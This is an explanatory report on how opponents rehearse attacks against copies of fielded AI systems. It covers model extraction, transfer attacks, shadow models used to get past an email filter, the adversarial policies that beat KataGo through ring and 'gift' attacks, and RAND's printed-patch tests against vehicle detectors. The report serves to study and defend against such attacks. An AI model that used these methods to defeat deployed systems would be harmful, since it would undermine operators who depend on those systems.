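# Fielded autonomous systems facing opponents who can rehearse against copies

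## What an opponent gains from a copy of the system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once switched on, chooses its actions without a person approving each one. Armies field autonomous drones and software that picks out vehicles in images. Companies use such systems to block malicious files, trade shares and answer customers. In each case, someone else may gain when the system fails. The operator is the side that fields the system, and the opponent is the side that studies it to defeat or exploit it.

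An opponent with a copy of a fielded system can rehearse, which means testing moves on the copy repeatedly, out of the operator's sight, before making any against the real system. A copy is anything that responds as the fielded system does, whether it is the same software or an imitation. Armies have long taken captured weapons apart, but an opponent can run a captured program a million times, starting from the same position each time, which is far more trials than a captured tank could withstand.

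Suppose a certain kind of trick works on one try in ten thousand. It is practically useless to an opponent who meets the system only once, and a failed attempt may put the operator on guard. An opponent with a copy can try a million variations, expect about a hundred to work, and use only the best of them in the field. Rehearsal helps only if it finds persistent faults, because a variation that worked on the copy by chance is no more likely than the others to work in the field.

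### Kinds of copy and the routes to them

The best copy is the exact software, including the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. An opponent may be able to get this from a downed drone. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* explains that militaries have a reason to put smaller models on the drone itself, because an enemy can jam its link to a distant computer. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that the Russian drone carried an unencrypted computer module. The lack of encryption removes one obstacle to reading the software but does not by itself give anyone a working copy. If the system uses an open-weight model, an opponent can get an exact copy of the model without capturing anything, because anyone can download and run its parameters.

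A partly reconstructed model is next in fidelity. Model extraction means rebuilding all or part of a model from its answers or from physical signals from its hardware. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish two motives for it in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. A thief who wants to save the cost of training needs only a model that does the task equally well, while an opponent on reconnaissance needs one that makes the same mistakes as the original, so that it can be used to prepare attacks.

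For many networks, no amount of questioning can recover the exact parameters. In a common type of network, doubling the parameters that feed into one artificial neuron and halving those that lead out of it leaves every answer unchanged, so an opponent cannot tell from the answers which version the operator has. This hardly matters to an opponent who only needs identical behaviour, but that can be impractical to obtain too. Jagielski and colleagues construct small two-layer networks that are extremely hard to copy by questioning. Copying one that is about 30 neurons wide and reads ordinary 8-bit pixels would take on the order of 256 to the tenth power questions, or roughly a million billion billion. The researchers designed those networks to be difficult, and they did fully recover some ordinary two-layer ones. An opponent who holds the hardware can also measure the power its chip draws, a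 method others have used to rebuild a network.

Copying a larger model usually produces only an approximation. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the imitator had all the original training data and settings, yet the replica matched the original on at most 93.4% of answers. The disagreements may well fall on the unusual inputs that an attacker cares about.

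A stand-in model is a looser imitation that the opponent builds from public data, public models or a similar product, sometimes using the real system's answers as a guide. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes how researchers trained such a model, called a shadow model, and used what they learned from it to get past Proofpoint's email filter.

The last thing an opponent may hold is a record of the system's observed behaviour. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an adversary who intercepts an agent's observations, and possibly its actions and rewards, and uses them to train models good enough to plan attacks on an agent the adversary has never possessed. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, trained networks on the recorded games of two card-playing programs and recovered most of their strength. A record does not respond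 to anything new, so it becomes a copy only when somebody trains an imitation on it, and that imitation must extrapolate to every situation the record does not cover.

| Kind of copy | Routes to it | What the opponent still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact software | Capture of a unit, theft, purchase, public release | Sometimes a view of the internals, if the hardware is sealed |
| Partly reconstructed model | Questioning the system; measuring captured or purchased hardware | Some of the parameters, and agreement on unusual inputs |
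| Stand-in model | Public release of similar models or data, purchase of a similar product, questioning | Many of the real system's own mistakes |
| Record of observed behaviour | Watching, interception | Anything to practise on, until someone trains an imitation |

### White-box access, black-box access and transfer

How much an opponent knows about a model is separate from how closely their copy matches it. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model design. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Most real opponents are somewhere in between. Someone who buys a sealed product has the exact software and can test it at length without being observed, yet may know nothing about its internals.

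White-box access is valuable because it lets the attacker compute, for every pixel of an image, which way to change it to push the model towards a mistake. Without the model's internals, the attacker has to find these changes by trial and error, querying the model. This can be surprisingly quick, as NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries. But queries to the fielded system go through the operator, who can limit or count them.

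An attack transfers when it is developed on one model and also works on another. An opponent can therefore build a stand-in, develop the attack with white-box access to it, and touch the real system only at the moment of attack. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) regard this as the most realistic and threatening kind of attack on image classifiers, since it works even when operators keep parameters secret and limit queries.

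### Best response and exploitability

Game theory has a measure of how much a copy can be worth. Take a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. A strategy is a complete rule for acting in every situation, and a fielded program amounts to one. The opponent's best response is the strategy that does best against that particular, known strategy. The value of the game is what the operator gets on average when both sides play optimally. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give the standard definition, which for the operator's side comes to this:

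**exploitability = value of the game to the operator − operator's payoff when the opponent plays its best response**

An exploitability of zero means that an opponent who knows the strategy perfectly gains nothing by it.

Suppose a guard robot watches one of two gates each night. An intruder picks a gate and gets in if the robot is at the other one. The operator scores 1 if the robot stops the intruder and 0 otherwise. The value of this game is 1/2. The robot can stop half of all intruders on average, whatever they do, by tossing a fair coin to choose its gate. Intruders can hold any robot to that average by choosing their gate the same way.

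Now give the robot a fixed rule: north gate on even dates, south gate on odd ones. An intruder who has copied the rule reads off tonight's gate, walks through the other, and succeeds every time. The operator's payoff is 0 and the exploitability is 1/2 − 0 = 1/2, as bad as it can be. Replace the rule with a 50/50 random choice and let the intruder know all about it. The intruder still succeeds only half the time, and the exploitability is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. With a lopsided choice, north on 70% of nights, the intruder always goes south and gets in 70% of the time, so the exploitability is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. (Gates that guard things of unequal worth call for unequal probabilities, as in the patrols at Los Angeles airport.)

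The randomness has to be real, though. If the robot's software computes its "random" choices from a stored number, a copy will make the same choices on the same nights, and the intruder will again succeed every time.

Anyone can see the best response when there are two gates, but nobody can compute it in Go, which has about 10 to the 170th power decision points. A copy of the system makes the search for it much easier. An adversary who keeps adapting is hard to train against, but Timbers and colleagues point out that once one side's strategy is fixed, the other side faces an ordinary single-player problem. It can then use the same trial-and-error training that teaches a program to play a video game.

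Researchers trained an exploiter against their own Go program, which was built on the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero and had won all its games against two established Go programs. The exploiter learned to beat the program however much computing time it had per move, although more time made the weakness slower to find. These wins depended on computer scoring at the end of the game; human players would have removed the dead stones and given the program the win. Other researchers later trained opponents against KataGo, another Go program. In chess, the exploiter beat only an early, half-trained version. It never won a game against later versions, so it had nothing to learn from. An opponent with a copy can search for a weakness but may not find one.

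Exploitability also doesn't measure how much searching an opponent must do to find the best response. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one hidden losing line is as exploitable as a program that resigns on the first move, since each loses every game to its best response. But an opponent would need more rehearsal to find the hidden line.

### Why learned systems are especially exposed

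An opponent who finds a fault in one drone's trained model has found it in every drone running that model, whereas human guards each have their own bad habits. Different product lines can share faults too. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues expect many AI agents to run on a small number of similar underlying models, with shared failures and security holes, and they suggest using more varied models as one remedy. *Trustworthy AI & UAS Technology* (2022), from the US Department of Energy's Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office, similarly warns that compromising one drone system can lead to the compromise of others that share assets such as datasets.

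Many learned systems learn only in training, and the software then stays the same until the next update. A person who loses five times to the same trick will usually try something else, but an unchanging program can lose to it thousands of times, and training an exploiter requires that repetition. Rubin repeated a published attack on ByteRL, the champion program of a computer card-game competition, by training an attacker against a fixed version of it for 250 rounds. Within the first 50 rounds, the attacker was winning 90% of its games.

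ByteRL's operator could not have learned from its competition results how vulnerable it was to a trained attacker. Rubin built a rival that looks ahead before it moves, and one configuration of it won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL. Attackers trained in the same way settled at win rates of about 90% against ByteRL and 62% against the rival. The comparison is a little rough, because the rival knew its attacker's deck list and its settings differed slightly from those in the head-to-head games, but these differences are unlikely to account for a 28-point gap.

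In the two-gate example, the fixed rule, the fair coin and the lopsided coin each stop half of the intruders who have not studied the robots and who pick a gate at random, so all three have the same average result against ordinary opponents.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, examined leading poker programs from an annual competition, where less than 0.024 of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand separated the top three in their matches. They then tested several such programs against a specialised opponent that knew each program's strategy but looked only one action ahead. The programs lost several big blinds per hand, while a player who folds every hand loses 0.75. A cleverer opponent could have won even more.

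In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), exploiters eventually won more than half their games against agents trained with every method compared. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested each agent against more than two thousand attackers. The agent with the highest average score collapsed against some of them, while a lower-ranked agent never did. The average may be the right measure for an operator who expects random trouble, but an opponent with a copy will choose the attack that causes the collapse.

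### What a rehearsed attack needs in the field

An attack that works in rehearsal can still fail against the fielded system. It works only if the copy was close enough to the real system, the opponent can produce the necessary inputs in the field, and the operator has not changed the system since the rehearsal.

The best measurements of how much a copy's closeness to the real system matters come from *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026). They trained 60 detectors of faked images, then slightly altered 2,000 fakes so that each detector in turn would pass them as real. The altered fakes fooled the detector they were made against almost 100% of the time. They fooled the other detectors on average 7% of the time with one method and 20% with another. The more two detectors had in common, in design or in training data, the more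 often fakes altered to fool one also fooled the other.

A single stand-in picked blindly is therefore a poor copy, but an opponent can build many. Mamede and colleagues also found that at least one alteration from a pool of stand-ins fooled the target 64% of the time, excluding stand-ins that shared the target's design or had seen all of its training fakes. That is an upper limit, since an opponent with one attempt would not know which alteration to send, and the detectors were mediocre to begin with. Still, an operator who tests against one stand-in and sees a rate of 7% has learned very little.

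A close copy must also reproduce the system around the model. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) took published attacks that hide road signs from image-recognition models and tried them on four commercial car models. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when attacks developed on one research model were tried on another. On the cars, 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle failed completely. The other two worked, and some of the successful attacks were completely reliable. One likely reason for the failures is that once a car's system detects a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it, so an attack must work at every moment of the approach. The copies used in rehearsal had no such memory.

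An attack also depends on how much of the input the opponent controls. An attacker in a laboratory can set every pixel of an image file, but someone hiding a truck with paint and netting can't control the light or the camera angle. In network defence, a malicious program altered to avoid detection must still run and do its harm, and NIST notes that attack methods designed for images often produce files or traffic that could not exist. Real attackers may not bother with such methods. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector could not classify with confidence, researchers found 100 built to fool it, whose makers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring.

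The operator controls the last condition most directly. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), which uses public image models as stand-ins for closed commercial ones, cautions against treating a result for one version as a measurement of another in the same family. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* likewise found that the attack settings that worked best against one defence often failed against others.

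Keeping a change to a system secret adds to its effect. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, some of them hardened against attack. The attacks worked better when the target and the stand-in model used to prepare them were both hardened or both unhardened. On one standard set of images, attacks prepared on an unhardened stand-in lowered the accuracy of unhardened targets by about 49 percentage points more than attacks prepared on the best hardened one. Against hardened targets, using the wrong kind of stand-in made a difference of less than 5 points on the same images. An operator who discloses whether the fielded system is hardened tells the opponent which kind of stand-in to use.

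But an updated system may keep many of its old faults if the operator retrains it from the same starting point. Developers commonly adapt a pretrained general model to the task. In the deepfake experiments, two detectors that shared a pretrained model were more vulnerable to each other's attacks, by 9 points with one method and 21 with the other.

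## The Go program KataGo and opponents trained against it

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu released in 2019, plays better than any person. Anyone can download it, so an opponent can practise against an exact copy for as long as they can pay for the computing.

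In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program against a copy of KataGo. The program beat KataGo almost every time but lost to amateurs. The researchers could set KataGo's strength as they liked and play thousands of games, so theirs is the clearest controlled experiment on rehearsing against a copy.

### How KataGo learned to play

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For a given board position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. The search follows likely continuations from the current position, runs the network on the positions it reaches, and selects a move. Programmers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network with no search plays about as well as one of Europe's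 hundred best players. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human.

The network learned by self-play, from games KataGo played against itself. Training adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to the moves the search had chosen, and its estimates closer to the actual results. A better network improves the search, which then supplies better moves to learn from. The version that the researchers attacked had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, equivalent to over 40 years on a single V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

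Idealised versions of self-play provably produce a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training runs have no such guarantee. KataGo trains mostly on positions from games against itself, so its training data rarely includes situations that neither side steers towards.

### Training an adversary against a frozen copy

The researchers kept KataGo unchanged throughout the attack. They could run its network on any position and read the output, but they chose not to use its weights. A buyer of a sealed product would have roughly the same access. KataGo's weights are public, so a real opponent could have used them too.

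The program trained against KataGo is an adversarial policy, or "adversary", meaning that it was trained only to beat one particular system. Its network started with random weights because starting from KataGo's weights would have broken the access rule and might have produced a slightly stronger Go player instead of one trained to exploit faults. The adversary played repeatedly against the frozen KataGo and trained only on its own moves, since training on KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

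The copy also let the adversary predict KataGo's replies. A Go program looks ahead by trying a move, then a reply, then a further move. In self-play, it can predict the replies with its own network because the other side has the same one. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network whenever it was KataGo's turn, so it planned around the replies KataGo was likely to give, even if a better player would have replied differently. This shortcut left out KataGo's own search, which would have taken far more computation to simulate, but it worked well enough.

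A network with random weights loses almost every game against KataGo, so an adversary that started there would have had as little to learn from as the earlier chess exploiter. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem with a curriculum. The KataGo project publishes networks from its whole training history, so the adversary could start against an early, weak one and move to a later one each time its win rate passed a threshold. Once the adversary was beating the final network playing without search, the researchers gradually raised KataGo's search to as many as 131,072 visits per move. The adversary could also learn a little from lost games, because its network was trained to predict details such as which player would end up owning each point.

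The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary got KataGo to pass when the adversary was ahead under the literal rules of computer scoring. After only 20 GPU-days of training, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Human players would not have accepted most of those wins, for the same reason they would have rejected the earlier Go exploiter's wins. The researchers therefore added a rule that stops KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games.

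Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary won by capturing stones. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days, or about three weeks on 100 GPUs, which they estimated to be 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) uses a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the share to 10%.

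This adversary won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search. Against the ordinary program at 4,096 visits, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. If each side plays black half the time, the value of the game is 1/2, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5.

KataGo became harder to beat as it searched more, but only slowly. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour for each move on expensive home hardware. Few operators could use that much computing for every decision.

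The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. The losses matter because a program could also beat KataGo by being better at Go, which would reveal no particular fault. Since the adversary is not better at Go, it must be winning through something specific to KataGo.

### The ring blunder

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group, which has few empty points left around it and cannot escape. An amateur would do this without much thought. KataGo instead plays elsewhere, and the adversary fills the last empty point next to the ring and removes the whole ring from the board.

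For most of such a game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, so an operator who relied on it as a warning would be alerted too late to respond.

Wu has suggested that the network learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. Rings are also rare in ordinary play, so self-play gives the network little practice with them. Wang and colleagues found some trace of the fault inside the network by comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a broken ring. The network's activity was fairly similar up to its 25th layer and then differed strongly in a few places in the 26th. Later training on ring positions changed the activity in those places.

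KataGo had been public for about three years by then, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the ring blunder before. People had played against successive versions of KataGo, but mostly to get better at Go, and players with that aim do not build positions that a competent human would easily refute.

### From KataGo to other Go programs

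Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. One reason is that the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, while the other programs kept replying differently.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, did much better after studying the adversary's games and learning to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the team. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. The same approach also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. Golaxy and FineArt are closed programs, so nobody outside the companies that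 make them could have trained an adversary on their networks.

For comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin started with a two-stone advantage and had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. In the deciding game he played ordinary good Go, avoiding fights and building territory. Shin needed two extra stones to win this way, while Pelrine could use the ring attack to beat an older KataGo even after giving it nine.

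The transfer rates of 6.1% and 3.5% would badly mislead the operator of a closed program, because replaying an automated attack does not show whether a person could adapt it. The trained adversary depended on details of KataGo's play, but the weakness it found was common to all these programs, and a person who understood the weakness could adjust the attack to each one.

The age of the copy also mattered. An adversary that beat the final KataGo network also did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a much earlier one. Adversaries that had learned to beat only that much earlier network did poorly against the later ones. An opponent with an old enough copy may be practising against faults that training has since removed.

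### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tested three defenses for a Go program. They judged each defense by training a new adversary against the defended program.

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-built positions in which a ring attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring. This training stopped the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the retrained networks, and it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits per move, still using rings but in a slightly different way.

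Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that beat the December 2023 network, and Wu added positions from its games to KataGo's training. Tseng's team then trained another adversary, which won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It made KataGo build a larger, more oblong ring, but the difference is trivial to a human and the defence is the same.

Another attack does not involve rings. KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it would normally take one back, but here Go's rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This saves a group that the adversary had apparently lost. The "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, which is a superhuman setting, but worked less well when KataGo searched more. KataGo had trained under the repetition rule, and its network receives an input marking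 the moves that the rule forbids, so it had the information it needed.

Waiting for someone to discover each new attack is slow, so Tseng and colleagues automated the process with repeated adversarial training. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against an adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to maintain its ordinary play. Each new version soon won over 95% of games against the adversary it had just trained on, at 256 visits, and it usually beat the earlier adversaries too.

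The last adversary still won 42% of games against the last KataGo at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary that, like an outside opponent, had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the defence helped somewhat. But the retrained program was worse at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits.

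Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. This ratio is bad for the operator, who has to find many attacks to train against, while the opponent needs only one that the operator missed.

KataGo and the other affected programs used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. If that was why they misjudged large rings, a vision transformer might do better, because it can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer to play Go from scratch. It reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals.

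The original adversary had never played the transformer program, yet it won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. That training took about 410 GPU-days, nearly three-quarters of the 563 used to train the transformer program. Because the transformer program was also vulnerable, convolution can't be the whole explanation for the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since training only against opponents of equal strength and similar style may never lead a program to explore such positions.

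| Program under attack | Wins by the original adversary | Wins by an adversary trained on the defended program | That adversary's training as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | 97% at 4,096 visits | – | – |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on hand-built positions | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of adversarial training | A few per cent at most | 59% at 4,096 visits; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
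| Transformer program | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

The shares include all the training each adversary inherited from earlier ones, which is why the figure for the lightly trained transformer program is so high.

The retraining made KataGo harder to beat. Attacks on the retrained networks took more computing for each percentage point of wins, and Wang and colleagues think that enough adversarial training might eventually make a successful attack require too much computing to be practical. But rings vary widely in their size, what is inside them and the state of the surrounding groups. People learn one idea that covers nearly all of these varieties, whereas KataGo's network seems to learn them more or less separately, so the next adversary can find one that the training left out.

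### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has changed a lot since the May 2024 network that Tseng and colleagues attacked. According to KataGo's training site, the project released transformer networks in July 2026 that are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones, and in August it began using them for self-play. The same broad change in design did not protect the experimental program in 2024, although KataGo's new networks are far stronger than that program. Their strength is weak evidence of safety, because the site's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, and the 2022 network also did very well in such games.

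At the end of 2026, a newly trained adversary could probably still beat KataGo, though with more effort than in 2022. KataGo still trains mainly through self-play, and none of the tested defences removed the weakness. A test against the new networks could show otherwise.

Easier ways of finding faults would help whoever uses them first. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which a trained agent plays badly. The paper contrasts it with the attack on KataGo, because MADRID needs no trained adversary and works with any design of agent. MADRID also gathers a varied collection of failures, whereas an adversary tends to settle on the first trick that wins. KataGo's defenders lacked that variety. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a population of different players and letting the program keep learning while somebody is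 attacking it.

### Rehearsal outside Go

People can also practise against a fixed program without having a copy of it. In April 2019, shortly after OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a video game between teams of five, OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games, which leaves about forty losses. The program did not learn during the event, so a team could return and retry whatever had nearly worked. But each game took human players a large part of an hour, and OpenAI could see all of them. Nobody trained an adversary against OpenAI Five over thousands of private games, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, so its record is little evidence of how it would have fared against one.

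An opponent of a fielded system will rarely have conditions as good as those in Go. Both Go players see the whole board, so the adversary always knew what KataGo was responding to. A practice game takes only computing time, and the board in rehearsal is identical to the board in the real game. Someone preparing to fool a drone needs a simulation of the terrain, the weather and the sensors as well as a copy of the software, and errors in any of these can spoil the result. The adversary could also place its stones exactly where it wanted them, whereas nobody can position paint on a moving vehicle that precisely. It also ran KataGo's network during the real games to predict the replies, though Pelrine's wins show that an opponent who has understood the trick doesn't need to do this.

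In some ways, though, Go is easier to defend than most fielded systems. The adversary could only place a stone or pass, so the defenders knew every possible move in advance. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly for this reason and partly because KataGo was already far above human level. Opponents in war or network defence have many more ways to act, including some the operator will not have thought of.

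Operators of almost any system can test defences the way these researchers did. When replayed against the May 2023 network, the old attack won 0 of 50 games, but further training brought the adversary's win rate back to 47%. Replaying an old attack therefore isn't enough to show that an update works. The operator has to commission a new attack on the updated system, with about as much computing as a serious opponent would use.

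The extra training behind that 47% would take less than 12 days on 100 chips. The researchers could do it only because Wu publishes KataGo's new networks, which let them practise against each repair as soon as it came out. An opponent who had captured only the 2022 version would have fielded an attack that no longer worked. Retraining should therefore protect an operator much better if the opponent cannot get the update.

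## RAND's tests of hiding a vehicle from image-recognition software

Someone hiding a vehicle from an aircraft has much less control over what the software receives than KataGo's opponents had. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, tested how much this matters. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. Their experiments are several years old but remain the main evidence for scepticism about the risk.

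In RAND's scenario, the operator is looking for one valuable object with aerial cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio signals. People could check only a small part of the data, so software sorts it and people review what the software flags. The opponent wants the software to miss the object. Zhang and colleagues assume the opponent has to alter the object or its signals, since anyone who had broken into the operator's network could do more harm than changing a few pixels would. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise describes cyberattacks on AI systems as often more practical than mathematical ones, provided the attacker has access.

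### What knowledge of the model was worth

The first RAND test took place entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 tiny colour pictures of ten kinds of object. It labelled 73% of new pictures correctly. They then attacked it by shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error, and tested five levels of opponent knowledge. Whenever the opponent lacked the exact model, they trained a stand-in, developed the attack on that, and relied on it also working against the original.

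| What the opponent had | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model (white-box) | 65 points | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 63 points | 10% |
| Its training data only | 57 points | 16% |
| Its design only | 58 points | 15% |
| None of these (black-box) | 55 points | 18% |

The exact copy therefore added only 10 points to what an opponent could do without one, partly because there was little left to gain. The black-box attack had already cut the classifier's accuracy to 18%, and random guessing among ten categories would be right 10% of the time.

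The stand-ins were also very close to the original. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-10 pictures are so uniform that models trained on different sets of them turn out much the same. In the training-data-only case, they had the opponent guess the design wrongly, but the guess was still the same type of network at half the size. They also blurred the stand-in's training pictures to imitate an opponent with a different camera, and the black-box attack still left the classifier at only 20%.

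The attack method probably matters too. It queries the model once and takes a single step, so it makes little use of an exact copy. Methods that take many small steps, querying the model after each, exploit that model more fully but often work less well against other models.

The deepfake detectors in the first section gave a very different result, since most attacks failed on every detector except the one they were made on. The 10-point gap was measured on only one small classifier, and Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating the test on the military's real models.

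Knowing more about the model also saved the opponent work. An opponent without the training data has to collect and label their own, whereas one who has stolen the exact model can start the attack at once. Zhang and colleagues advise operators to protect the parameters and the training data first, but their figures don't clearly support that order. Knowing the design alone added 3 points to the black-box result, knowing the data alone added 2, and knowing both added 8. Knowing the parameters as well added only 2 more. Retraining the networks from another random start might change differences this small.

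### Shelved models and scrambled inputs

An operator who fears theft can keep spare models. In the version Zhang and colleagues tested, the operator splits the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, fields one and stores the rest. If someone steals the fielded model, the operator replaces it with a spare. The thief's copy then no longer matches the model in use and can serve only as a stand-in for it. A spare model is a simple kind of reserve mode, a behaviour the operator hides until it is needed.

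The operator has to split the data because spares trained on the same data would be too similar. In the table, an opponent who knew the data and design did almost as well as one with the exact model. But splitting the data gives each model less to learn from, which makes it weaker. When Zhang and colleagues trained three models on a third of the data each, the black-box attack left them at 10 to 12% accuracy, compared with 18% for the single model trained on all the data.

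These figures suggest, roughly, that keeping a replacement model on the shelf is worthwhile only if the chance of theft is above 60 to 80% and the operator notices the theft. If a theft occurs, a replacement at 10 to 12% is 2 to 4 points better than a stolen single model at 8%. If no theft occurs, the operator has given up 6 to 8 points for nothing. The real threshold would be higher, because the stolen model has the same design as its replacement and would be a better stand-in for it than the one used in the test. Zhang and colleagues also recommend shelving only where a white-box attack is very likely. An operator with plenty of data would lose less by splitting it.

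Another defence is to scramble every image in a secret way before it reaches the model, and to train the model on scrambled images. Zhang and colleagues tried shuffling the pixels, which made attacks much less effective however much the opponent knew about the model, but lowered the model's accuracy by 20%. Networks of this type recognise objects from patterns among neighbouring pixels, and shuffling breaks up those patterns. The defence also depends on keeping the shuffle secret. A drone would have to carry both the shuffle and the model, so an opponent who captured one and could read its software would have both.

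### The Jeep and the printed patches

The classifier in the first test gave one label to a whole picture, and the opponent could alter every pixel. Software that searches for vehicles has to locate each one within a larger scene, and someone on the ground can change only a small part of it. The usual attack is a patch, a printed pattern computed to keep the software from detecting the object beside it.

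Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with dense foliage and open high desert while a photographer filmed it with a drone from up to 400 feet. They put patches on the Jeep and on the ground along its route, and ran three detection models on the video. Two of the models were trained on satellite images of built-up areas, and the third on drone footage of a Humvee in the desert. The researchers computed the patches with full knowledge of all three models, which is the best case for an opponent.

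Before printing the patches, the researchers added them digitally to images from the models' own training sets, and detection fell to nearly zero for all three models. The printed patches were much less effective. With the camera about 100 feet up, they could still confuse the software, which in one example mistook the Jeep for two separate objects. Above that height, the camera could no longer make out the pattern clearly and the effect disappeared.

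The two tests differed in more than printing. The digital patches appeared in the kind of scene each model had trained on, but the printed ones were tested in desert, which two of the models had never trained on. None of the models had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. All three still located the Jeep in most frames without a patch, so the patches had working detectors to disrupt.

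An opponent can make up for distance with a bigger patch. With the same camera, the patch has to be four times as wide at 400 feet as at 100, and 250 times as wide at 25,000 feet. Surveillance aircraft carry better lenses than this drone did, but they may also watch from far to one side. Zhang and colleagues estimate that patches would need to be at least the size of football fields, which is too large for anything that moves.

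A patch must cover enough pixels in the image to work, and the operator has some control over how many it covers. A good enough detector can recognise a vehicle from fewer pixels than a patch needs, so the operator can shrink each image before analysing it. The operator can also run separate models at several sizes and compare their answers. An opponent would then need a patch that works at every size.

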